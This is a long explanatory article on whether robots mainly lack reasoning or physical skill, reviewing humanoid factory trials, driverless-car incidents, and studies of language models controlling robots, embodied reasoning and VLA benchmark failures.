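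Later drones needed even less equipment. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including three former champions of the Drone Champions League. The drone had a single forward-facing camera, and its neural network sent commands straight to the motors.

### Robots at work

Unlike landing a jump, factory work requires a robot to do a job correctly all day. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Its job was kitting, which Infobae describes as taking metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placing them on trays in the order each vehicle needs. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* calls the work assembly, but the more detailed accounts mention only sorting.

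The 96% success rate is Google DeepMind's own figure for what it calls a pilot. The press accounts don't include the number of attempts or define what counts as one. If errors are independent, a 96% success rate per bracket would mean the robot filled a tray of ten correctly only 66% of the time, while 96% per tray would mean it placed about 99.6% of the brackets correctly. The robot also corrected gaps that appeared on the trays, and the figure may count those trays as successes.

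*Передовые гуманоидные роботы уже трудятся на заводах Mercedes-Benz* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the planning model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the task. The model apparently had to keep its place in a sequence that the factory had already set. That is useful, but much simpler than working out what to do when the fridge has broken down. The 96% figure covers the planner and the action model together, so we can't tell from it how much the planner contributed.

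Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the models improved a lot with a few more weeks of training and lost very little performance when they moved to the real line. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining errors, the last 4%, to be difficult to eliminate, UA.News reports. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, said that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. We would expect this trade-off if robots got good at a job mainly by practising it. But a robot that reasoned well might face the same trade-off, because knowing how to do a task, such as tying a bow, doesn't guarantee the dexterity to do it.

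DeepMind also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. The company reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the task, and that movements were 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success rate appear to be relative, so a task that used to succeed 40% of the time, for example, would now succeed between 52% and 80% of the time. Even a doubled rate could leave a robot failing one time in five. Much of the visible progress has been in dexterity. Most of these examples test what hands can do, and the previous version could already tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

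At the Robotics Summit in Boston in late May 2026, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told NDTV that most of the humanoids people see are "being teleoperated, or they've got very specific paths and chores". In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely. For example, 1X promoted its Neo as the first humanoid ready for consumers, but a person off to the side was steering it. Teleoperation can show that a robot's motors and joints are good enough for a task, but the person supplies all of the reasoning and much of the perception.

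NDTV also describes the humanoids working at Hyundai and BMW as trials. Charlie Kemp of Hello Robot, which sells robots to people with limited mobility, said nobody really knows what a robot can do until it tries the actual task. But William Okazaki of the sensor maker Renesas said AI had greatly accelerated progress, and the report credits VLAs with much of the improvement in robot hands. This fits the moderate version of the sceptical claim quite well, since a learned model can improve a robot's grip without improving its plans.

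Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that Agility Robotics has deployed hundreds of its Digit robots to carry items across warehouses. The company's chief technology officer considers moving boxes in controlled settings feasible, but thinks a robot butler is not yet feasible because current systems are unreliable at complex jobs. Weave Robotics has machines folding laundry in several San Francisco laundromats. Both jobs are narrow enough that a robot rarely has to decide what to do next.

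### Driverless cars in unusual situations

Driverless cars have operated among the public for longer than humanoids and have met many unplanned situations. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and to traffic lights across the city. Driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

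Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the incident. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm its choice before it proceeds. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. These employees answer questions and can suggest a route, but the car still drives itself, unlike a teleoperated humanoid.

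The cars had apparently detected the dark traffic lights, and they had the right rule for them. The immediate failure was in the system for getting human help. But a human driver who passes several dark lights in a row soon concludes that the power is out and stops working out what to do at each one. Waymo's remedy was for people to draw that conclusion and send the cars information about the outage, so that the cars could act more decisively.

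In an earlier failure in Phoenix, in December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. The cars had apparently detected the pickup, but Waymo reported that its software wrongly predicted the pickup's path because it wasn't moving in the direction it faced. Most people would see the tow truck and conclude that the pickup was going to follow it.

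The worst case was mainly a failure of perception. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had classified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the woman, although her legs were in view of a camera. Pulling over would have been sensible if the crash had been a minor side impact.

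The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped, then drove around a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Since the car stopped, it had probably detected the bus, and its mistake seems to have been in deciding when it could go. Waymo recalled the software in December.

Four notorious cases can't show how often each kind of failure happens, but they make it hard to argue that only perception is missing. Better cameras would probably have prevented only the Cruise accident. Engineers can fix the others one at a time, by adding a rule for towed vehicles or a feed of outage data. A sceptic can fairly reply that this patching has put driverless taxis into regular service in several cities. But in December 2025, Waymo described a design that goes beyond patches, with a fast network for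 immediate driving and a vision-language model to help with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road.

### Are data and touch the bottleneck?

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who rejected central planners in 1991, now argues that touch is the main obstacle to useful humanoids. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises companies that hope to teach robots manual work from videos of people. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object starts to slip. Brooks adds that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare sound and pictures for a network, but there is no comparable tradition for touch.

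Robot hardware also lags behind the human hand, which has about 17,000 tactile sensors, according to Newman. Some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, slightly more than a human hand, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip. But he writes that none of these robot sensors can yet withstand heavy use. Google DeepMind nevertheless advertises "human-level dexterity" for Gemini Robotics 2.5 with hands that have 22 degrees of freedom, though a robot hand that can bend in as many ways as a person's may still feel far less.

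In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years, or roughly 877 million hours, to read the text used to train a large language model. The touch data used for Gemini Robotics 2.5 covers 5,000 hours, about 175,000 times less. The comparison is rough because an hour of handling objects and an hour of reading contain very different information, but even a large correction would leave a gap.

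Atlas seems to be a counterexample, since it practiced for millions of hours in simulation. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for walking and flying, but he considers it much less reliable for handling objects, where the outcome can depend on tiny details of friction and shape that a simulator gets wrong. This would explain why robots that can do a spinning jump still have trouble with ordinary housework. NDTV reports that companies are filming people as they cook at home or work in an Indian textile workshop, but Brooks expects this kind of data to fall short. Xinrui Bi of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot said at the Boston summit that robots can't yet run fully on their own at scale "because there is not enough data".

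Developers of general models reply that a robot doesn't have to learn every task from scratch. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it can transfer skills even between the two-armed ALOHA 2 and the Apollo humanoid. If recordings from one robot help many others, companies can pool them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* claims that the model can complete some tasks it was never trained on. Version 2.5 extends the pooling to touch data, and Infobae reports that robots can now learn new tasks in weeks instead of months.

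These results weaken the simplest form of the data argument, in which every new robot and every new chore needs its own large set of recordings. However, the small amounts of new data add to a very large amount that the model had already learned from, and the figures come from the company that sells the model. It is also unclear how widely the reduction in data applies. Jacobs reports that Dominik Boemer of FEV Consulting, which advises robot manufacturers, said there is no clear benchmark for how much training would take a robot from folding shirts to doing several household chores.

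Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that are useful now and collect data as they work. His examples are Waymo's cars and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. But a robot that sorts parcels will mostly collect data about parcels, so this approach may close the gap for some jobs long before it does for housework.

Brooks and Goldberg are often cited to support the view that robots mainly lack physical skill, but a shortage of data could also hold back robots' reasoning. Newman makes this point about physical common sense. Language models learned common sense from a huge stock of existing text, but nobody has a comparable stock of recordings to teach a robot whether a nursing-home resident's uneven step is normal or the start of a fall. With too little of that experience, even a robot with excellent hands could catch someone who isn't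 falling.

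## Does general reasoning make robots perform better?

Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some put a general language model in charge of a robot and measure how well it performs. Others train the robot's own policy to write out reasoning before each movement, and compare it with a policy that moves immediately. Writing out reasoning improves performance in most published tests. However, robots trained on reasoning keep part of the benefit even when they write nothing while operating, and much of the useful text describes where things are rather than what can be inferred from that.

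### A language model at the controls

In *Claude plays robotics*, a 2026 study for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Berman, Ilie and colleagues connected twelve general language models to several robot bodies. The simplest were toys: a pendulum to balance upside down, a one-legged hopper, and a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that it could not have been in any model's training data. The harder ones were simulations of the four-legged Unitree Go2, with 12 joints; the humanoid Unitree G1, with 29; and a seven-jointed Panda arm in a kitchen. The researchers also let some models drive a real Go2 around an office.

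The models had up to four ways to control a body. In direct control, the model chose every motor force or arm movement itself. In programmatic control, it wrote a Python program that ran the robot. It could also train a policy by reinforcement learning, designing the reward itself, or send commands to a policy that someone else had trained.

Language models were too slow to run many of these tests in real time. A legged robot needs roughly 83 decisions a second to keep its balance, but a model takes 2.5 to 5 seconds to make one, even without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model worked on its next command to a toy or a legged robot. Their balance results are an upper limit for a much faster model, and these models couldn't achieve them on a real robot. The researchers left the simulator running for the arm, which has a fixed base and can't fall over.

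A composite score averages normalised results over all bodies and tasks except one set of navigation tests. It ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, the weakest model, to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest. Because the score mixes pendulums with humanoids, it is more useful for comparing models than for judging how good any of them is.

In direct control, the models mostly failed. Each made 200 attempts at the arm's tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, and the success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5% (11 successes). Newer models got further before something went wrong, and more often reached and grasped the right object. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. The Go2 was easier, and the best programs kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance.

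A separate test helps explain why models that can write working software fail at moving a plate. *ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 vision-language models on 8,795 multiple-choice questions about recordings of real robots. The models had to pick either the picture that would follow from an action or the action that led from one picture to the next. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.4%, compared with 95.6% for people and about 25% for random guessing. Most errors came from misreading the picture when the action was a goal such as "close the microwave", and from faulty geometry and physics when it was a list of seven numbers for the arm.

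The models in that test came out in 2025 or earlier, so the scores are probably out of date, but the pattern of errors still matters for the dispute. Someone could call the geometric errors failures of reasoning, since the model has to work out what a 20-degree turn of the wrist does to a cup. A follower of Moravec would say that people don't reason about their wrists, and that the models lack a physical skill that step-by-step thought can't replace.

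Berman and colleagues found support for the second reading when they gave the models tools that provided information about where things were but didn't improve their reasoning. With one tool, the model could move a small red X over the image from the gripper's camera to learn which object was under the X and how far away that object was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the arm's tasks from 6% to 32%. For the walking robot, the tool was a compass reading, which helped in every configuration they tried.

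### Does thinking longer help?

Most recent language models can write out private reasoning before they answer, and the user can set how much. This allows a simple experiment that varies only the amount of reasoning and keeps the same model and robot.

The clearest evidence comes from eleven navigation tasks in which the model sent speed and turning commands to a pretrained walking policy. The tasks included finding a hidden red sphere, getting through a maze and returning to the start from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 whether it wrote no reasoning, had a fixed reasoning budget or could reason with no fixed limit. Opus 4.7's scores varied by only 4 points. But Mythos Preview scored 40.2 on the setting that encourages brief thinking and 54.1 on the one that allows the most.

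Elsewhere, thinking longer made little difference or did harm. Newer models wrote worse programs for the pendulum and the hopper when given more room to think, perhaps because they over-engineered simple problems. Only GPT-5.4 gained much from longer thinking when controlling legged robots. With the arm, the Claude models' performance hardly changed, and across all models the extra reasoning seemed to hurt.

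This is evidence against the idea that robots perform better when their models reason longer. It is weaker evidence against reasoning in general, since a model may also reason without writing anything down. Mythos Preview's gain also came on tasks where another policy controlled the robot's legs. Longer reasoning may help only once the model is good enough and has little motor control to do.

Tests on the real Go2 showed that sensible reasoning can go wrong. The researchers had drawn a crosshair in the middle of the robot's camera image, and Opus 4.6 used it to keep straight in a hallway. When a small trash can appeared, the model recognised it, concluded that it was out of the way because it was left of the crosshair, and walked on. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected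 in a glass door and headed for the door.

Better perception would have prevented both accidents, but one navigation task was designed to remove the need for perception. The model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write the whole sequence of commands in advance, without a camera. Most models struggled at first and improved after a few practice runs. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs. So the models also had trouble planning without visual input, although turning a map into exact distances and angles is partly a spatial skill.

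### A language model as supervisor

The language models did far better when they could supervise a pretrained VLA, MolmoAct, than when they moved the arm alone. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, changed or replaced it.

On 40 tasks that MolmoAct already knew, every combination still did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often. Adding one of these supervisors to a robot that is already well trained for a fixed job would probably make it perform worse.

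The researchers then used the same kitchen scenes to create three tasks that MolmoAct could not complete at all. Among the supervisors, Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the tasks, and Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 also improved on MolmoAct's performance. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, where the proposals were good. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted them much less often, so they seem to have noticed that MolmoAct was failing, even when they couldn't correct it.

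This is fairly good evidence that a general model can give a robot something that its perception and motor control don't. MolmoAct's movement skills were the same with and without a supervisor, so any gain had to come from the language model. But each model had only 36 attempts at the new tasks, and the gain could come from better object recognition, general knowledge or reasoning. The comparison of thinking budgets doesn't settle which, because it apparently covered only the familiar tasks.

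The study is also already dated, because it did not include Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon or GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that taught itself to paint with a robotic arm. Scores rose with almost every generation, so these models may be better at direct control than the study's low figures suggest. The effect of the interface still matters for safety, because a model that seems harmless when it has to move each joint may be quite capable with a good controller.

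### Robots that write before they move

The other line of research trains the policy itself to write out its reasoning. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the technique in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Before each movement, their VLA restated the task, wrote a plan, chose the current step and named a direction such as "move left". It then gave the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image.

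The researchers had other AI models, rather than people, label 60,000 recorded demonstrations. An object detector marked the objects, software worked out the direction of movement from the robot's joint data, and Google's Gemini 1.0 wrote the plans and short explanations. The policy then learned to produce this text, followed by the movement.

A robot policy trained to write out its reasoning succeeded more often than OpenVLA, a policy built on the same vision-language model and trained on the same demonstrations without the reasoning text. Each policy made 314 attempts on a real WidowX, a small robot arm, and many of the tasks involved new objects or instructions. With the camera in its usual place, the reasoning policy succeeded 66% of the time and OpenVLA 44%. With the camera moved, the rates were 64% and 30%.

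A third policy generated text only about the steps of the task, leaving out the positions of the gripper and the objects. It succeeded 48% of the time with either camera position. With the usual camera, text about the steps added 4 percentage points, and the more detailed text about the scene and the movement added another 18. With the camera moved, the gains were 18 and 16 points. Much of the benefit came from closer attention to the scene, which a sceptic would count as perception.

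Still, some of the tasks required the robot to draw a conclusion. To "put the edible object in the bowl", it has to decide which object is food. With the usual camera, the full version succeeded 88% of the time, while OpenVLA and the policy that wrote only about steps each succeeded 25% of the time. These are small samples, apparently eight attempts each. The text could also hurt performance. When the robot had to put a mushroom in a tall cup, success fell from 80% without the text to 30% with it.

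On the hardest tasks, a person could interrupt the robot once with a remark such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT would rewrite the robot's reasoning to match. With this help, the success rate rose from 32% to 80%. The text therefore had some influence on the robot's movements, but this doesn't show that it faithfully describes how the policy normally chooses actions.

### Training gains and run-time gains

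There are at least three possible explanations for the improvement. The extra text may have given the policy information it lacked, writing may give the network more computation before it acts, or the policy may use the intermediate conclusions. The comparison with OpenVLA rules out a difference in pretraining, because both policies started from the same pretrained model. But the labels came from Gemini and an object detector, so the writing policy could still have gained information from those models.

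In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) built variants of the same technique to tell these explanations apart. They ran 121,500 trials in simulation, mostly simple kitchen tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark, and 444 on a real robot.

One experiment tested whether extra computation helps without reasoning. It made policies produce meaningless filler about as long as the reasoning, so the network did a similar amount of extra computation. The policies with filler succeeded in only about 64% of the simulated trials, compared with 67.4% for an ordinary VLA, so the content of the text must matter. However, the network had only about one billion parameters, and a larger one might make better use of the extra steps.

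They also separated what a policy gains by learning from reasoning from what it gains by writing it at work. Let $s_0$ be the success rate of a policy that never had any reasoning text, $s_T$ that of a policy that trained on the text but writes nothing at run time, and $s_{TR}$ that of a policy that does both. The total gain then splits into two parts:

$$s_{TR} - s_0 = (s_T - s_0) + (s_{TR} - s_T)$$

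The first bracket is the training gain and the second is the run-time gain. To measure $s_T$, the researchers used reasoning dropout, which leaves the text out of some training examples so that the policy learns to act with or without it. In simulation, the full method reached 76.6% and the silent policy 76.4%, so training accounted for 9.0 of the 9.2 points gained and writing at run time for only 0.2.

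Results on the real robot were different. The ordinary VLA succeeded 50.5% of the time and the full method 77.5%, a gain of 27 points. The silent policy reached 60.4%, so writing out reasoning at run time added 17.1 points. Another silent policy, which learned to write reasoning before it learned to move, reached 69.4%. Compared with that policy, writing at run time added 8.1 points. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the true gain could be zero.

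Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks were too alike. If the same plan always goes with the same task, a policy can memorise it and doesn't need to write it out. The real tasks varied more. When the policy that wrote nothing out failed there, it mostly picked up the wrong object or ran into an obstacle, mistakes that text about positions and movements would help to prevent. So even the run-time gain may be due in good part to better perception.

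Writing out the reasoning also slows the robot down. The full method chose about one action a second, even on a powerful chip with optimised software, while the policies that didn't write out their reasoning managed three or four on ordinary hardware. A robot that has to react quickly, for example to catch a falling cup, would be better off keeping the training gain and skipping the written reasoning.

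### Choosing what to reason about

If much of the value lies in the content, it should matter what the robot reasons about. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, by Ganai, Luo and colleagues, introduces R&B-EnCoRe, a method that selects the useful text automatically. For each demonstration, it generates different combinations of several kinds of text, such as the plan, the visible objects and the next move. It then favors the combinations that make the demonstrator's action easier to predict.

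Let $C$ be the scene and the instruction, $A$ the action in the demonstration and $Z$ a candidate piece of reasoning. Each candidate gets the weight

$$w(Z) = \frac{p(Z, A \mid C)}{q(Z \mid C, A)}$$

The numerator, $p$, is the probability that a policy would write $Z$ and then take the correct action without being told that action. The denominator, $q$, is the probability that a model that already knows the action would generate $Z$ as an explanation. Suppose two candidate explanations both have $q = 0.1$, but $p$ is 0.04 for "move right" and 0.01 for a list of every object in the sink. Their weights are 0.4 and 0.1, so the method picks "move right" 80% of the time. The final policy trains only on the text the method picks.

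The researchers report that a policy trained on selected reasoning did 28% better at manipulation than one trained on all the kinds of reasoning text. This appears to be a relative figure from tests on a real WidowX robot, in which each of four policies attempted nine tasks 13 times each. Adding up the results for the individual tasks, the policy with selected reasoning succeeded in 94 of 117 attempts, 27% more than the 74 successes of the policy with all of it. The policy with no reasoning succeeded 62 times.

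The difference came entirely from unfamiliar situations. On familiar tasks, the two reasoning policies each succeeded in 35 of 39 attempts. When the target object was new, the policy trained on everything succeeded in only 14 of 39 attempts, compared with 17 for the policy without reasoning and 29 for the one with selected reasoning. Indiscriminate reasoning can apparently teach a policy to attend to things that mislead it.

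None of the four policies wrote any text during these trials, so the 28% gain came from training. That figure may slightly overstate the method's advantage, because the policy with all the text needed some extra training before it could act without writing. In a smaller comparison in which the policies did write, selected reasoning again did better in cluttered scenes, and it cut the time per step from more than five seconds to about three. Grasped objects often slipped while the robot was still writing.

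| Study and setting | Attempts per policy | No reasoning | Reasoning in training only | Reasoning in training and at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zawalski and colleagues, WidowX, usual camera | 314 over both cameras | 44% | Not tested | 66% |
| Zawalski and colleagues, WidowX, moved camera | 314 over both cameras | 30% | Not tested | 64% |
| Chen and colleagues, simulation | 13,500 | 67.4% | 69.3–76.4% | 76.6% |
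| Chen and colleagues, WidowX | About 111 | 50.5% | 60.4–69.4% | 77.5% |
| Ganai and colleagues, WidowX | 117 | 53.0% | 63.2% with all text, 80.3% with selected text | Smaller separate test |

Selecting reasoning text helped much less in simulation. The success rate on LIBERO-90 was 75.9% without reasoning, 78.6% with all the reasoning text and 79.5% with the selected text. The last two rates are too close to tell apart with 1,800 attempts each, although the selected text was only half as long.

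In simulation, the method favoured the next move, the gripper's position and the current step, and tended to drop the sentences that explained why a move or step was right. Those explanations look most like reasoning to a human reader, but they added little to the prediction of the next action. However, the method only measures what helps to predict a demonstrator's action, and in demonstrations of ordinary tasks, the reason for a move rarely changes the move.

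Ganai and colleagues also tried the method on navigation and driving. The navigation score doubled, from 19.6 to 39.4, and the predicted collision rate for a car fell from 0.38% to 0.30%. In these tests a model drew a path on recorded images or data, and no robot or car followed it. For navigation, the model wrote its own training text, so the improvement didn't come from a larger model's knowledge, although the model saw the correct path when it wrote its explanations.

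### Reasoning that steers a fixed policy

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, make the strongest case that reasoning helps at run time. At Carnegie Mellon University, they trained a vision-language model to write free-form reasoning followed by a short instruction such as "move the red block left". A separate policy carried out the instruction. They never changed that policy, so motor skill stayed constant, which is necessary for a fair test of whether better control explains the progress.

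The experiments used tasks that are hard to solve from a single glance. In one set, the robot had to push coloured blocks into patterns, such as a V made from a red moon, a blue cube and a yellow star. In the other, two simulated arms packed groceries. The movement policy for the blocks made mistakes, so the model had to detect failed pushes and try something else. Small models did this badly before training, and some continued as if their last instruction had worked.

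For the blocks, the model trained in two stages. It first imitated reasoning written by Gemini 3 Flash, including some from failed attempts, which show mistakes and recoveries. It then practised on examples that contained only the expert's instruction, so it had to write its own reasoning. Another model rewarded it if its instruction matched the expert's and its reasoning explained the choice. For the groceries, human operators supplied the demonstrations, and the model had no examples of reasoning to copy. This makes it less likely that it merely absorbed a larger model's explanations.

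Memory also helped. When Gemini 3 Flash could read its own previous response, its success rate rose from 44.9% to 51.0% at arranging blocks in a line and from 52.3% to 57.6% at making a V. The previous response contains a plan and an estimate of progress that the current picture may not show.

Wu and colleagues report that, on both sets of tasks, their model outperformed one that had learned to give instructions without reasoning. With the blocks, it also did better on unfamiliar tasks. They also compared it with models that had used reasoning only in training, and varied how much it could write at run time. They conclude that the writing itself causes part of the improvement. In contrast, the silent policy did just as well in Chen and colleagues' simulation, but those tasks were short and repetitive, and the text followed a fixed template.

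The Carnegie Mellon result also differs from the weak effect of thinking budgets in Berman and colleagues' tests, probably because the Carnegie Mellon model had learned what to reason about for its particular robot, while the chatbots relied on habits learned from mathematics and programming. If so, general reasoning may not help a robot much without quite specific training.

The comparison still can't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. The text that gives the movement policy its next instruction also describes the scene, so some of the gain may come from looking at the scene more closely, as it did with the WidowX. Both sets of tasks were simulated, and the movement policy for the blocks already followed a wide range of instructions reliably. A good plan would help a robot much less if its policy failed to follow half of its instructions.

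## Do robots work out new tasks or repeat familiar movements?

A robot that succeeds in 95 of 100 trials may have worked out what to do each time, or it may have learned one movement that happened to suit nearly all of them. A test can distinguish these possibilities only if it includes counterfactual changes, which make the learned movement wrong. Nuisance changes, such as a reworded instruction, are not enough because a robot that repeats the movement still scores highly.

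The most widely used benchmark for VLAs, a set of simulated household tasks called LIBERO, contains hardly any counterfactual changes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different places. A policy that scores above 90% on LIBERO could therefore be repeating what it learned in training.

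### The plate and the bowl

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that a high score can hide. The researchers studied π0.5, a successor to π0, after further training on LIBERO. One of its tasks was to put a bowl on a cabinet. When they asked for the plate instead, the robot could still grasp the bowl cleanly and put it on the cabinet, following much the same path as in its demonstrations.

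Poor motor control is an unlikely explanation, because the robot moved well. The network might have ignored the word "plate", in which case other changes of wording should make no difference either. It might have failed to find the plate in the image. Or it might have registered the new word and detected the plate, but the instruction was similar enough to a familiar one to trigger the familiar movement. Experimenters can distinguish between these explanations by moving objects, changing words and editing the network's internal state.

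### When the old movement is wrong

Zhou and colleagues built a version of LIBERO with larger changes. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It even made its usual movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

Moving the target object hurt performance just as much. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once it was more than about 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place. The stronger π0.5 still sometimes succeeded at up to about 0.4 units.

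However, some of the benchmark's published scores are unreliable. Chen and colleagues report that the released code read each instruction from a file's name instead of its contents. In the tests with reworded or changed instructions, the policy received the old instruction while the software scored it on the new task. A policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed nearly all the changed tasks, and any policy would have seemed unaffected by rewording. The fault did not affect the tests that changed only the objects' positions.

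Chen and colleagues corrected the fault and tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, another open VLA. Averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with 2,000 trials for each figure, the success rates were:

| Change | Correct action | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | Same | 96% | 92% |
| New appearance of objects | Same | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap places | Different | 27% | 1% |
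| New target or goal | Different | 26% | 20% |

π0.5 would score 91% on a benchmark that included only the two nuisance changes and 59% on one that averaged all four changes. The 59% score looks like moderate robustness and hides the large gap between the two kinds of change. The new tasks were feasible. In one group, a hand-written program given the position of every object completed 90 of 100 trials with a new target, while π0.5 succeeded 11% of the time.

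On some benchmarks, a policy can do almost as well without instructions as with them. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one VLA normally and another with the instructions hidden. On 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the VLA without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, and the normal one 47.8%.

In the LIBERO benchmark, a policy can succeed without instructions when the scene reveals the task. In the Object group, each scene went with a single task, and the policy without instructions succeeded 99.6% of the time, slightly more often than the normal policy. In the Goal group, ten tasks shared one scene, and the policy without instructions succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the normal policy. A policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks would succeed about 10% of the time.

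Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Lian and colleagues express the problem as a limit on what training data can teach:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction adds to what the scene already reveals about the action. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If every scene has only one task, the right side is 0 bits, and the network can learn what to do from the picture without using the words. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, the limit rises to $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

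The RoboCasa result shows that those 24 tasks are a poor test of whether a robot uses its instructions, let alone reasons about them. It doesn't show that the normal policy ignored its instructions, because the two policies learned separately.

### What the robot does instead

To see how robots fail, Chen and colleagues examined 381 trials in which they had changed an object's position or part of π0.5's instruction, with a person watching each trial and labelling the robot's behaviour. In 69% of trials, the robot did a familiar task instead, usually the original one but sometimes another from its training. In 27%, it did what the change required, or came close. In 4%, its movements broke down and had no clear aim.

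These labels involve judgement, so a second person independently labelled 117 of the trials. The two labellers agreed in 91% of cases on whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour. The 69% figure may understate how often the robot falls back on familiar behaviour. In 90 of the trials, the familiar behaviour could still have been right, for example because the target had moved by only 10 centimetres. Without those trials, the share rises to 87%.

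Few of the failures looked like malfunctions. π0.5 carried out a coherent, familiar behaviour in 264 of the 280 trials in which it did not do what the change required. A supervisor who watched only for jerky or aimless movement would have missed about 94% of the failures.

The trials also suggest that the policy responded to language. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once, the robot carried out another task from its training in 21 of 30 trials. A policy that ignored the words would have continued with the original task.

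The camera images also affected the arm's movements. In nine trials, the researchers kept the instruction the same, put another object in the target's usual place and then shifted that object by 10 centimetres. In all nine, the arm adjusted to the shift but picked up the wrong object. Chen and colleagues call this pattern instruction-action binding, meaning that the instruction selects a familiar movement and the camera images adjust its details.

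A single word can have the same effect. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces a simulated coffee-making test in which a robot must pick one of two objects. All the objects and positions had appeared in training, so the robot already had the necessary movements. GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time in the layout where the instruction said "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time in the layout where the instruction named a colour.

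Guessing at random would score 50%, so confusion alone cannot explain a score of 5%. The network had apparently learned to move down in response to "red", because the red object had been at the bottom in training. When the red object was at the top, the robot still moved down. The word strongly influenced the robot's movement, but the robot wasn't using it to locate objects.

### Swapping the network's internal state

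Watching a robot cannot show what caused its choice, so Chen and colleagues also intervened inside the network. Before π0.5 generates a movement, it stores an encoded version of the images and the instruction, which its action component then uses. The researchers recorded this stored state at the start of one task. During another task, they inserted it each time π0.5 generated its next movements, but left the robot's real surroundings and instruction unchanged.

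The experiment covered 50 pairs of tasks, with four trials each. In 109 of the 200 trials, the arm ended up nearer to the object from the inserted task than to its own target. This never happened in 200 control trials, in which the robot kept its original state and always completed its original task. The same procedure redirected GR00T-N1.7 in 121 of 200 trials.

This is good evidence that the stored state helps choose where the arm goes. But the robot never completed the inserted task, so the trials don't show that the network stores complete movements and plays them back. The inserted state also contained an image from the start of the other task and didn't update as the arm moved, so the robot was in effect acting on an outdated image of a different scene.

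The swap replaced the images and the instruction together, so it can't show which of them redirected the arm. Chen and colleagues took recordings from a real arm, replaced only the stored instruction or only the stored images, and checked where the predicted movement would go. Replacing the instruction changed the target in about three-quarters of 48 pairs, and replacing the images did so in about a fifth.

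### Two routes from an instruction to a movement

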